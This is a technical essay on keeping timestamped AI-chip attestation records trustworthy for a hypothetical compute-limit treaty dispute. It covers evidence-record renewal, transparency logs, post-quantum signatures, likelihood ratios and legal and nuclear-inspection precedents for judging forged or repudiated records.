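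### False and missing reports

A timestamp doesn't show that a report is true. If State A's firmware recorded only half of the training, the incomplete log would get as good a timestamp as a complete one. The IETF makes a similar point about transparency logs for website certificates, which make it easier for others to notice when an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person but don't prevent it.

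Haber and Stornetta argue that early timestamps can still make some documents more credible. Their example is a company that handles many documents, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company timestamps every document on the day it is written, then by the time anyone knows which ones are incriminating, it is too late to alter them. This argument is weaker for State A's main log, because State A knew about the 10²⁶ ceiling in 2028 and had a motive to falsify the log from the beginning. It is stronger for details that only became important later, such as how much of the 2028 training went into a model released in 2035.

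A timestamp also does not show that State A included every report. Philippe and colleagues faced the same problem with undeclared nuclear sites. They divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points and give each point its own place in the tree, whether or not it has a site. If the United States suspected a location, it could ask North Korea to open that entry. An empty entry would show that North Korea had declared at the outset that nothing was there, and inspectors could then visit the location.

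The same approach could work for chips. Each day's tree would hold an entry for each registered chip for every hour, containing either a report or a statement that the chip didn't make one. If State B later learned that a chip had been running on day 40, it could ask State A to open that chip's entries. State A would have to produce the chip's reports or show that it had declared the chip inactive, and it couldn't change its answer after 2028. The system still wouldn't cover unregistered chips.

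### How linked logs reveal later removals

Deleting one item from an ordinary Merkle tree doesn't affect the proofs for the others, as Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007) note in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, a standard for long-term archives. This helps a hospital that has to erase a patient's file, but it would also let State A delete 500 embarrassing reports and still prove the dates of the other 479,500.

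An inspector can detect the deletion by asking for all of the day's entries. To reproduce the published root, State A would have to supply all 480,000 entries, or at least their hashes, and 500 of the hashes would have no matching reports. State A should therefore publish the number of entries with each root. If each entry's position corresponds to one chip and one hour, the inspector can also see which chips the missing reports came from and when.

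Linking the days protects against the loss of an entire day. If the tree for day 41 includes the root from day 40, State A can't later claim that it never lodged a root on day 40. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state sign each new declaration together with a hash of the previous one, which commits it to its whole history. Perry and Zhukov link the records of each warhead over its life so that nobody can alter the earlier ones. If State B lost its first 89 roots, it could still check the whole run against the last one, but it would know only that all the reports existed by day 90, not that each existed on its own day.

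Transparency logs can efficiently show that nobody has removed anything. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. Its root is H(H(a, b), H(c, d)), where H means hashing two values together. After two more entries with hashes e and f, the new root is H(old root, H(e, f)). The operator supplies H(e, f), and anyone who kept the old root can compute the new one and compare it with the operator's. If the operator had removed b, the two wouldn't match. Other log sizes may need more hashes, but the number grows slowly with the size of the log.

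The operator could still keep two logs and show each to different people. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* warns that such inconsistent views can defeat its auditing methods. Some logs now rely on witnesses, independent parties that sign each new checkpoint after checking that it is consistent with the earlier ones. The specification *tlog cosignature* lets users require signatures from a certain number of witnesses before trusting an entry.

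TrustFabric, a Google team that develops transparency log software, expects quantum computers to be able to forge the elliptic-curve signatures of both logs and witnesses, which would let an operator hide a second log. The team has added support for ML-DSA. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) proposes signing the checkpoints of a log for software releases with both ECDSA and ML-DSA. For State A's archive, a simpler safeguard is for every witness to store the roots it has checked. Even if someone forged every witness's signature on a false root in 2041, that root would differ from the ones the witnesses stored in 2028.

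A complete log can also show that a disputed report was never in it. To prove that it didn't issue a certain timestamp, the operator of the system that Buldas and colleagues designed can present all the entries for that period and show that they reproduce the published value. If State B claimed that State A had submitted a particular report on day 40, State A could reveal all 480,000 hashes for that day and show that the report's hash wasn't among them.

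## Renewing the protection of records already signed

A timestamp signed with RSA or an elliptic curve protects State A's reports only until someone can forge the timestamp too. An archive that depends on signed timestamps has to add a new one before the old one fails, and repeat this for as long as anyone might need the reports. RFC 4998, a standard for doing this published by Gondrom and colleagues in 2007, defines the evidence record, a structure that preserves a proof of existence through a chain of successive timestamps.

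### Building the first tree

State A first hashes each report, its signature and its certificates. RFC 4998 treats these files as a group. The archive sorts each group's hashes, joins them and hashes the result to get one value for each report. It then combines these values in a Merkle tree and asks a timestamp authority to sign the root.

The archive also sorts the hashes wherever it joins two branches. A verifier can do the same, so a proof doesn't have to record which hash goes on the left. But the proof then no longer shows a report's position in the tree, so State A would have to write the chip's serial number and the hour into each entry for inspectors to see which reports were missing.

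### Renewing the timestamp

Suppose in 2030 RSA starts to look weak but SHA-384 is still secure. The archive hashes the old token and asks an authority to timestamp that hash with a stronger signature scheme. State A has 90 tokens, one for each day of the run, and can put them in one tree and request a single new timestamp. The tree has seven levels above the bottom, so each report's proof grows by seven hashes and one token.

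The archive can do this without opening the reports. The weakness in RSA affects only the signatures on the tokens, and the hashes still tie every report to its root and every root to its token. Protecting 90 small files therefore protects all 43.2 million reports. After that, the archive only has to watch for weaknesses in the newest timestamp and the hash function.

### Rebuilding the tree

A weak hash function damages the link between the reports and the root. Suppose someone can find a second workload log with the same SHA-384 hash as the genuine one. Both logs lead to the same root, and a new timestamp on that root would cover them equally. The archive therefore has to go back to the original reports and hash them with a stronger function, H, before the old one fails. For each report d with existing evidence E, it computes

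H(H(d) ‖ H(E)),

where ‖ means joining two values. These results form a new tree, and an authority timestamps its root. H(d) distinguishes the genuine log from the second one. H(E) carries the earlier dates forward. Without it, the new timestamp would show only that the report existed on the day of the rebuild.

A computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second would get through the 133 gigabytes of measurements in under five minutes. But State B and the newspapers have only the roots, so State A would have to rebuild the tree and deposit the new roots with them. If State A had lost a report by then, that report's proof would last only as long as the old hash stayed secure. Published roots carry no signature, so they never need a timestamp renewal, but they do need this rehashing.

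During the rebuild, the archive should hash the stored models and firmware with the new function, as well as the reports. Each report contains SHA-384 hashes of firmware and, in the proposed workload log, of the model's weights. If State A could find a different model with the same hash as a 2028 snapshot, it could show inspectors that model instead without changing the report. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so hashing 90 daily versions would take about two days at the same speed.

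If State A encrypts its training transcript before timestamping it, the evidence record covers only the encrypted file. Re-encrypting the transcript with a newer cipher produces a different file, which the record does not cover. Gondrom and colleagues also warn that an owner may be able to choose a different key that decrypts the file to different content. State A could avoid both problems by joining the unencrypted transcript to a secret random number and timestamping a hash of the result.

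The Bouncy Castle cryptographic library already supports both kinds of renewal, according to Keyfactor's *Evidence Records Help Renew Expiring Timestamps* (2022). In *On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann proved evidence records secure against attackers who can work forever but only up to a fixed speed. That model does not cover the sudden arrival of a quantum computer. Their *A Security Analysis of Techniques for Long-Term Integrity Protection* (2016) allows for faster machines and quantum computers, and proves a simpler chain of timestamps secure, assuming that every authority gives the correct time and that the archive replaces each scheme before it fails.

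### Renewal in 2030 and in 2036

Suppose State A gets RSA timestamps for its reports in 2028 and renews them with a post-quantum timestamp in 2030. RSA and elliptic curves break in 2035, and an inspector checks the archive in 2041. The table compares this with an archive that waits until 2036 to renew.

| What the inspector checks in 2041 | Renewed in 2030 | Renewed in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The report's hash leads to the root in the 2028 token | Pass | Pass |
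| The 2028 token has a valid RSA signature | Pass | Pass |
| The later token covers the 2028 token | Pass | Pass |
| Nobody could forge RSA signatures at the time of the renewal | Pass | **Fail** |
| The later token's signature scheme is still secure | Pass | Pass |

With the early renewal, the 2030 token shows that the 2028 token already existed in 2030. Nobody could forge an RSA token then, so the 2028 token is genuine. The reports therefore existed in 2028, when nobody could forge the chips' signatures either.

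The late renewal proves only that the token dated 2028 existed in 2036. After the break, State A could have forged both the log and a token dated 2028, then taken the token to an honest authority in 2036. The authority would see only a hash and would correctly certify that it existed in 2036.

RFC 4998 requires each timestamp to have been valid when the next one was made, and that check fails here. Verification software can't detect the failure from the file alone. The inspector has to supply the date the algorithm was broken, using what people know in 2041 rather than what the archive expected in 2030.

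Renewing a record after a break still provides some assurance, because it rules out a forgery made after the renewal. The 2036 token shows that State A didn't invent the log in response to State B's allegation in 2041, though State A could still have invented it a year after the break. Schrock (2026) is therefore slightly too strong in writing, in *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)*, that renewing after a break provides no additional assurance.

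If someone had secretly broken RSA in 2029, the 2030 renewal would fail the same check. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records, with different hash functions and with authorities that use different signature schemes. If one scheme turns out to have failed early, the archive can rely on the other record. State A should declare from the start that it keeps two records. Otherwise, a forger could produce one and claim that the other never existed.

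Every renewal also adds another authority that might be dishonest. A dishonest authority could sign a token in 2036 and date it 2030, which would make the late archive look like the early one. *Assessing Trust in the Long Term Protection of Documents* (2014) argues that trust declines over time as the number of trusted parties grows. If each authority had an independent 2% chance of being dishonest, the chance that all five authorities in a chain were honest would be about 90%.

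### What to store with each report

Along with the date, the archive has to store the material for the checks that a verifier made in 2028, so that an inspector can repeat them in 2041.

| What to store | What it shows in 2041 |
|---|---|
| Certificates from the chip up to the maker's root | The maker vouched for the chip's key |
| Revocation responses from 2028 | The maker had not withdrawn those certificates |
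| Reference measurements and the firmware itself | The chip was running approved code |
| Nonces and evidence of who issued them | The chip signed after receiving the nonce |
| The result of the 2028 check and the rules it followed | What the verifier accepted at the time, and why |
| The maker's list of issued device keys | The maker had made a chip with that key |

NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that gives a device certificate's status in real time, so a query in 2041 would at best return the certificate's status in 2041. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists expired certificates among the causes of failed verification, so the archive also needs software that can check whether a certificate was valid in 2028 rather than at the time of the check. An IETF wiki page explains how to list and download NVIDIA's reference files, which have separate identifiers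 for each driver and firmware version.

RFC 4998 requires the archive to preserve the data needed to verify its timestamps. The format has an optional field for certificates and revocation data, but no timestamp covers that field. State A should put the chips' certificates and revocation data in the hash tree with the reports. Otherwise, State A could forge a revocation notice in 2036, backdate it to 2027 and use it to disown a damaging report. A genuine revocation-status response from 2028, protected by the same timestamp as the report, would contradict the forged notice.

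*A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems* (Dilly and Martina, 2026) proposes a similar package for ordinary signed documents. An archive validates the old signature, stores the result with the certificates, revocation data and validation policy, and protects everything with a post-quantum timestamp. The original signing system doesn't have to change. The package can't make a record trustworthy if the archive captured it after the old signature scheme was broken, or if a faulty validator approved it.

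Tests in PreserveEU, an open-source evidence-record service, covered part of this design. The median time to issue a token was 6 milliseconds with ML-DSA-87 and 437 milliseconds with the slower of two SLH-DSA versions. A complete evidence record took up about 39 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87 and 265 kilobytes with the slower SLH-DSA version. Even with the slower version, State A's 90 daily tokens would take less than a minute to issue, and their records would total about 24 megabytes.

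Validating the old signatures takes far longer. Dilly and Martina's prototype took about 100 milliseconds to validate each RSA-signed document. At that rate, checking one day's 480,000 reports would take about 13 hours, although State A could divide the work among several machines. The prototype used a local token issuer with no independent source of time, and Dilly and Martina didn't test renewal.

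### How a list of device keys exposes invented chips

A list of every device key the maker had issued by 2028 would expose any chips that a forger invented after the break. The maker puts the keys in a Merkle tree and publishes the root and the number of entries. If State B later produces reports from 13,300 invented chips, inspectors won't find those chips' keys in the tree. State B can't add the keys in 2041 because the root would change.

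The maker can prove that a key is missing from its list without releasing the whole list, if the list is in numerical order. Suppose the list contains the keys 12, 27, 41 and 58, and State B presents a chip with key 35. The maker shows that 27 is the second entry and 41 is the third, which leaves no place for 35. This requires a tree that preserves positions, unlike the sorted trees in RFC 4998. With five million chips, the two proofs would contain 46 hashes, or about 2,200 bytes. An auditor must check the full list once to confirm that it is in order.

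NVIDIA already has the information for such a list, since it keeps the public half of each GPU's identity key. It also collects device identities and certificates when customers use its attestation service. Its Device Identity Services site offers root certificates, public keys and certificate policies, but an agreement would need a commitment to a complete list of device keys. For its switch trays, NVIDIA has several certifying authorities at each factory. If it does the same for GPUs, the list would have to combine all their records, because genuine chips left off it would look invented.

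The list wouldn't stop State A from rewriting the reports of its own real chips. The list also depends on the maker's honesty in 2028, since the maker could include 13,300 spare keys for later use. Factory inspections and sales records would make that harder to hide. Publishing the number of entries would reveal how many chips the maker had produced, so the maker might resist.

### Kao's study of AI audit records

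*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) studies the closely related problem of protecting audit records that hospitals and drug companies using AI may have to keep for ten years or more. Kao's employer, Codebat Technologies, makes a system that writes one fixed-size record for each AI job. Each record contains eight 32-byte hashes, which cover the model, code, input, output and hardware attestation, among other things, and takes up 320 bytes with an elliptic-curve signature. This record is closer than NVIDIA's current report to the workload log an AI agreement needs.

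Kao defines three security properties against attackers with quantum computers:

- **Audit integrity:** An attacker who can request genuine records for any events still can't produce a valid record that the system didn't generate.
- **Non-equivocation:** An attacker can't produce two different valid logs with the same summary hash.
- **Binding:** An attacker can't make one record valid for two different events.

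Kao's bound on an attacker's chance of violating audit integrity is the chance of forging the signature plus the chance of finding a hash collision. For each of the other two properties, the bound is just the chance of finding a collision. An old log signed with ECDSA would therefore lose audit integrity once quantum computers could break ECDSA, but it would keep the other two properties as long as its hash function was secure.

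The audit-integrity proof has a gap because Kao counts a second valid signature on the same record as a forgery, but the stated assumption about the signature scheme doesn't rule out such a signature. The proof needs strong unforgeability, which the design by Prabel and colleagues is meant to provide. The gap matters little for a record's contents, which would be the same under either signature.

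The model's assumptions are a bigger problem for an arms-control archive. Kao assumes that the system generating the records is honest and that its key stays inside trusted hardware, but State A would own that system. The definition of non-equivocation also does not cover an operator who signs two logs with different summary hashes, so auditors still have to compare the summaries they received.

Kao then describes three ways to move an existing system to post-quantum signatures. The table applies them to State A's 43.2 million reports.

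| Method | Post-quantum signatures needed | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid signing of new reports | 43.2 million | The same hardware and maker as before |
| Re-signing old reports one by one | 43.2 million | The re-signer's honesty, and that nobody had altered the reports first |
| Signing Merkle roots for batches of 4,096 old reports | 10,547 | Whoever built the trees, and that nobody had altered the reports first |

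Hybrid signing does not protect reports that the chips have already signed, but the computation needed to re-sign them is manageable. Kao uses approximate published speeds, on one processor core, of 5,000 signatures a second for ML-DSA-65 and five for SLH-DSA-128s. At those speeds, re-signing ten million records with ML-DSA-65 would take about 34 minutes. Re-signing State A's reports would take 2.4 hours with ML-DSA-65 but 100 days with SLH-DSA-128s. Signing only the batch roots with SLH-DSA-128s would take about 35 minutes, plus the time to hash the reports.

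### Why re-signing is weaker than renewal

Kao's re-signing service adds a post-quantum signature to each old record, but doesn't get the date from an independent party. If State A runs the service, it can forge a report in 2041, sign it with its own post-quantum key and backdate the signature to 2030. It doesn't need to break the new scheme, because it has the key. Anchoring a Merkle root has the same weakness if State A signs the root and nobody else receives a copy.

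In a renewal, an independent authority certifies that the old evidence existed in 2030, and the inspector can check for themselves whether the 2028 token was still secure at that time. Dilly and Martina similarly point out that a post-quantum signature over a date shows who signed it but doesn't establish that the date is correct. Schrock also warns that a renewal based only on material signed by the operator provides no evidence beyond the operator's own claim.

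Having an outside notary re-sign the records helps, but the inspector still needs the old evidence. Geihs and colleagues describe notary schemes in which each new notary checks the previous attestation, issues a new one and deletes the old one. A later verifier can't tell whether the notary checked properly. Kao's method keeps the original report, but once ECDSA is broken, the inspector can't tell from the report's signature whether the report was genuine when the notary saw it.

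Re-signing still stops State B from inventing reports in State A's name, just as an outer signature from State A's host computer would. A re-signer can also certify that it checked a report's signature, certificates and measurements, which a timestamp authority can't do. State A would do best to have a neutral archive check the reports in 2030, sign the results and get an independent timestamp for the reports and results together. Kao's batch roots would become much stronger evidence if State A sent them to that archive or published them before the break.

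### The September 2026 Internet-Draft

*Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)* (Alhemeiri, 2026) proposes an extension of RFC 4998. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It is an individual proposal with a planned status of "Experimental", not an adopted standard. Alhemeiri posted the first version on 3 September and a revision three days later, which expires in March 2027. The draft comes with working software, but Alhemeiri notes that its security argument has had no independent cryptographic review.

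Each link in the proposed chain is a new signature on the same data, made with a different scheme before the previous scheme breaks. The link includes the name of its scheme and a hash of the previous link. A receipt from a transparency log shows the latest possible signing date. To show the earliest possible date, the signer includes a value from a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers. State A's chips could use such values as nonces if both states trusted the beacon.

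The US beacon that Alhemeiri uses is also vulnerable to quantum attack, because it signs its values with RSA. But the values form a chain of hashes, so an archive that keeps an independent copy of the chain could still recognise a forged value after RSA is broken. Ordinary errors can also cause the beacon's signatures to fail. On 5 September 2026, Alhemeiri's software received beacon values whose signatures didn't verify under either the new key or the previous one.

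RFC 4998 already tells archives to renew a timestamp when its signature scheme weakens, and the new timestamp can use a post-quantum scheme. Alhemeiri's draft nonetheless presents the ability to survive a broken signature scheme as something RFC 4998 lacks. The draft does add a requirement to record each scheme explicitly, and evidence from logs and beacons. The log evidence is optional, so a verifier who doesn't specify trusted logs must rely on the signer's claim about the date, as with re-signing.

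The proposed format protects less than RFC 4998 in two respects. Every link signs the same SHA3-256 hash of the data, and the format has no field for a replacement hash if that function weakens. The links also don't cover the earlier log receipts. If the signature scheme behind a 2028 receipt broke, the 2030 link could still show that the data existed by 2030, but the 2028 date could be forged. Under RFC 4998, the 2030 renewal would cover the 2028 timestamp itself and so preserve its date.

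## How much weight a record deserves in a dispute after the break

Some attestation records will reach 2041 with no timestamp or renewal from before the break. Many of them will be genuine, but nobody will be able to tell from the signatures which ones are. Anyone judging the dispute between State A and State B will still have to decide how much weight to give such records.

### Forged defences, forged accusations and repudiation

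After the break, State A could forge a workload log that clears it, and State B could forge reports that incriminate State A. Either forgery would require private keys and a file consistent with whatever else survives from 2028. State A could also repudiate a genuine report by claiming that State B forged it. State A would only have to persuade others that State B could have forged it, and would need no keys or false file.

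There has already been a case of forged evidence in arms control. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. Voice of America reported that the IAEA had compared their format, contents and signatures with correspondence from Niger's government. The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo written four days later, doesn't dispute the finding and says a foreign government had supplied the documents. Comparing signatures wouldn't expose State B's forgeries, but comparing the contents with a third party's records still might.

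Iran's response to another accusation shows how a state can repudiate evidence, whether or not that evidence was genuine. An IAEA report (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of documents about alleged work on high explosives and a missile re-entry vehicle. In 2008 Iran sent the agency a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but called the documents "forged". Iran Watch's *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims* contains another Iranian objection, that the evidence is an electronic file with no original. Every attestation record is also an electronic file with no original. The chip's signature normally makes up for this, but it can't after the break.

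### The weight of a record as a ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim:

likelihood ratio = P(record if the claim is true) ÷ P(record if the claim is false).

A judge updates an opinion by multiplying the odds held before seeing the record by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, which means the record has no weight.

Suppose the claim is that State A stayed under the ceiling in 2028, and the record is a complete set of reports with a log showing 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If State A complied, it would almost certainly have this record, so the top number of the ratio is about 1. Suppose also that if State A exceeded the ceiling, there is a 30% chance that it could and would produce the same record. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. A judge who began with even odds now has odds of 3.3 to 1, a probability of 3.3 ÷ 4.3, or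 about 77%.

| State A's record in 2041 | Chance that a violator would produce it | Likelihood ratio | Probability of compliance, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never renewed, after the break | 30% | 3.3 | 77% |
| No realistic way to falsify it | One in a million | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |
| Matches a root that State B has held since 2028 | 2% | 50 | 98% |

The one-in-a-million row is roughly what people mean when they call a signature "proof". That figure is too generous for any real record, because State A could have extracted keys in a laboratory or run firmware that logged only half of the training. State B's copy of the root rules out a forgery made after 2028 but not these older kinds of fraud, so the last row allows 2% for them. If that 2% is right, making the signature harder to forge hardly changes the result.

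The 30% is a subjective estimate that a judge can break into parts. For example, there might be a 60% chance that State A could forge signatures by 2041, a 70% chance that it would take the risk, and a 70% chance that its file would match all the other surviving evidence. Multiplying these gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%. Copies and sales records held by others reduce the third probability.

The number of reports, 43.2 million, does little to strengthen State A's case because the reports aren't independent. A state that can recover one chip's key can recover others, so one successful forgery programme would explain all the reports. Their combined ratio should therefore be not much above 3.3, whereas ten independent records with a ratio of 3.3 each would together give odds of about 170,000 to 1.

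Observers who start from different opinions will still disagree after seeing a weak record. If State B's allies initially saw a 20% chance that State A had complied, a ratio of 3.3 would raise this to 45%. State A's allies might go from 80% to 93%. A ratio of 50 would bring the two groups to 93% and more than 99%, close enough that they might accept the same finding.

The same arithmetic explains why repudiation is easy. Suppose an informant gives State B a genuine 2028 report from an undeclared chip. If State A had cheated, there might be a 60% chance that such a report would reach State B. As long as the chance of forgery is one in a million, the ratio in favour of cheating is 600,000. Once a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that State B would forge the report if State A were innocent, the ratio falls to 2, and the report loses nearly all its weight even though it is genuine. If State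 A can persuade the judge that the chance is 50%, the ratio falls to 1.2.

### The states most likely to have an early break

A 30% chance of forgery may be too low an estimate for a dispute between State A and State B, although it would be far too high for two companies arguing over an invoice. The states with most reason to negotiate limits on AI computing are those with large AI industries, and advanced AI has already found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings, but they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". A government with such a lab on its territory could learn of a forgery method early and order the lab to keep it secret.

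Many of the same governments are paying for quantum computers. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) notes that many countries have launched national quantum strategies since 2021, while international governance of the technology is still emerging. An intelligence agency with a working machine would want to hide it for as long as its rivals kept using the old encryption. Britain kept its reading of Germany's wartime Enigma messages secret until the 1970s. A state without such a machine can't prove that it lacks one, so a denial from State B would carry little weight.

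A fast quantum computer could recover the keys of all 20,000 chips without opening any of them. It would therefore avoid the difficulty of attacking chips one at a time, which sometimes reassures experts on hardware security. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't plausibly open and probe thousands of chips individually.

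### What courts presume about old electronic evidence

Courts often have a rule about who must prove that a document is genuine. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation, a qualified electronic signature, which is one made with an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Courts must presume that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate and that nobody has changed the data, so a party that disputes the timestamp has to produce evidence against it.

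A chip's own signature wouldn't normally qualify, because its certificate comes from the chip maker rather than a supervised provider. State A could still buy qualified timestamps for its daily roots. A token that State A forged after the break wouldn't legally be a qualified timestamp, because no provider issued it. But a court couldn't detect the forgery by examining the token, and State B might have to show that the provider had no record of issuing it.

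Germany's code of civil procedure treats a document with a valid qualified signature as authentic unless facts raise serious doubt, and a public break of the signature scheme would probably be such a fact. Germany's 2017 law on trust services also requires people who need signed data over the long term to protect it again before the old signature loses its security value.

Under Rule 901 of the American Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record must first produce enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. The party can do this by describing the system that made the record and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person certify such records in writing, including copies that the person has matched by hash. The jury then decides how much weight to give the record. Under these rules, quantum attacks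 seem more likely to reduce the weight of forensic evidence than to make it inadmissible, since a record with a 30% chance of being false could well reach the jury. *Quantum Attacks Targeting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), however, warns that such attacks threaten admissibility.

Rule 901 also has a shortcut for authenticating documents that are at least 20 years old, were kept where a genuine document would likely be, and are in a condition that raises no suspicion. State A's reports won't be 20 years old until 2048. Even then the shortcut would help little, because it depends on the reports' real age, which the two states would be disputing.

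These presumptions suit ordinary litigation because few litigants can forge a modern signature, and challenging every contract would be too slow. Neither reason applies well to two states that might both be able to break the signature scheme. National authorities also supervise the EU's qualified providers, and State B has little reason to trust a timestamp from a company that State A's government supervises. A court can order a company to hand over its servers and can punish false testimony, but few international bodies could do either to State A.

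The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states that accept its jurisdiction, has no comparable presumption for electronic signatures and weighs evidence freely. When Bahrain challenged 82 of Qatar's documents as forgeries in a territorial case in the 1990s, Qatar eventually told the court it would no longer rely on them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the court allowed a state to rely more on circumstantial evidence when its opponent had exclusive control of the territory. State B could make the same argument about a data centre it was never allowed to enter.

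### How inspectors treat signed data

Nuclear inspectors already assume that the operator of a site may try to deceive them. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption*, by Coram, Hymel and colleagues, describes sealing devices that Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, built for international inspections. Each device signs its messages before they enter the operator's network. If someone tries to open a device, it destroys its keys and falls back on a default key, which alerts the inspectors.

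The first generation of these devices shared one secret key with the inspectors' computers, so its messages were weak evidence for third parties for the same reason as the shared-key tags in AMORT-V1. Later generations keep a private key inside the device. Coram and colleagues relied on it taking decades to work out this key from the public one, but a quantum computer would do it sooner.

Inspectors also supply the sealing device and can prepare it at their own headquarters, an advantage State B lacks because State A owns its accelerators. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a common division of work for monitoring equipment, in which the host country certifies that a device is safe to allow in, the monitoring country authenticates that its reports are accurate, and either can veto its use. AI accelerators would need a similar joint check before 2028, because neither state could examine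 scrapped chips in 2041.

The problem becomes harder when many states need to trust the same data. The nuclear test ban treaty has monitoring stations around the world, and *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a Sandia paper, recommends public-key signatures for them because every member state can check these. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, still teaches station operators to generate key pairs and install certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. For inspectors' tablets, Mukhortova and Afonin's *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data* lists integrity, authenticity and non-repudiation as requirements, and a classical signature would stop providing non-repudiation at the break.

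*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a system that Sandia researchers in the 1980s thought solved the whole problem. It gives each party a separate authentication channel. Nobody could forge data undetected unless all the parties colluded, and no party acting alone could reduce the others' confidence in the data. The second property prevents repudiation, but it holds only if nobody can break another party's channel. If two states both signed with elliptic curves, a single quantum computer would defeat that protection.

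The safeguards community has started to consider this. Gariazzo, Poczatek and colleagues (2021) assessed whether quantum computers could break the data security standards that the IAEA prescribes, in *Quantum Information Science And Its Implications For International Safeguards*. Their recommendations cover historical data as well as current and future data.

When inspectors can't rely on a signature, they look at where the information came from and whether it is consistent. In the Iranian case, the IAEA asked the country that had supplied the documents about its forensic tests. It also received information from more than ten other countries, including procurement and financial records, and interviewed people who took part in relevant activities. It judged the information "overall, credible" because independent sources agreed on technical details, people and dates. A fabrication would have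 been less likely to match all of these sources, although sources that copied one another would add little evidence.

Findings of this kind can express degrees of confidence. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, quotes a definition of verification as collecting and analysing information to make a judgement about compliance. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) explains that American compliance reports use phrases such as "likely violation" when the data or the obligations are unclear. A body judging State A could likewise publish its likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, so governments with different starting opinions could work out their own conclusions.

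### Rules to agree on in advance

An agreement could settle many of these questions in 2028, before either state knows which rule will favour it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) treats all verification tools as imperfect and recommends combining them to cover one another's weaknesses. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registers of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting power meters that owners could add to existing hardware. None of these proposals was designed for judging old signatures, so the table separates the sources' suggestions from inference.

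| Rule | Existing proposal or precedent | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date for unrenewed records | Government deadlines for replacing RSA and elliptic curves | Giving later claims based on those records no weight |
| Duty to renew | German law, and Philippe and colleagues for nuclear declarations | Counting a missed renewal against the owner |
| Copies held by each side | Philippe and colleagues for nuclear declarations | Keeping daily roots of chip reports this way |
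| Inspection | Ansari for data centres | Keeping the results as evidence for a later dispute |
| Power data | Ansari and the UN Scientific Advisory Board | Keeping readings that don't depend on classical signatures |
| Chip inventories | Ansari, and Aarne and Petrie | Lodging a dated copy of the register with both states |

The states could set a cut-off date of the end of 2031, the US federal deadline for replacing classical signatures, and give no weight to a classical signature alone unless the record's owner renewed it by then. This way they would not have to argue about when the break happened. But State A could strip damaging records of their weight by not renewing them. The rule should therefore stop a state only from relying on its own unrenewed records. Its opponent should still be able to use any that match a root lodged before the deadline. A fixed date also gives no protection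 if someone secretly breaks the signatures in 2029.

Philippe and colleagues suggest that states regenerate their commitments with a new combination of hash functions if doubts arise about the old ones. An AI agreement could make renewal compulsory and treat a missing archive as evidence against its owner. The strength of that evidence depends on how often compliant states lose archives. Suppose a violator has a 70% chance of having no convincing archive. If a compliant state has only a 5% chance, a missing archive has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.7, or 1/14, and lowers a 50% probability of compliance to about 7%. If compliant states lose their archives 35% of the time, the probability falls only to 33%. A harsh rule could therefore condemn a poor or badly organised state for a clerical failure. Requiring the other state to complain within 60 days of a missed renewal would give the owner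 a chance to correct it.

If each state keeps its own copy and the two differ, they can't settle a dispute, so the states would still need the published or neutral copies described earlier. Perry and Zhukov's warhead-tracking system could help catch mismatches early, because it lets each state periodically challenge the other to reveal selected past entries. If State B made such a challenge every year from 2028, it would probably discover a conflict while the engineers who ran the training were still available.

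The two states could also try to resolve a mismatch privately first. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, members should do this where possible before turning to an inspection, but they keep the right to one. Open Nuclear Network (2024) says that this process has received far less attention than detection and inspection. For chip records, a private stage would be safe only after both sides had lodged their roots, since State A could otherwise learn from State B's questions which entries to rewrite.

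Ansari considers on-site inspection possible with today's technology but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Its main weakness in this case is that State A will probably have scrapped the chips by 2041, so inspectors would have to count them in 2028 and leave signed paper copies of their results with both states. In 2041 they could still rerun parts of the declared training, but that wouldn't rule out an undeclared second run.

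Perry and Zhukov also trust official warhead inventories because a state that kept a false second database would risk losing track of its own weapons, and foreign surveillance might reveal the inconsistency. This argument is weaker for accelerators, because losing track of a few hundred of them is an accounting problem, which is far less serious than losing track of warheads.

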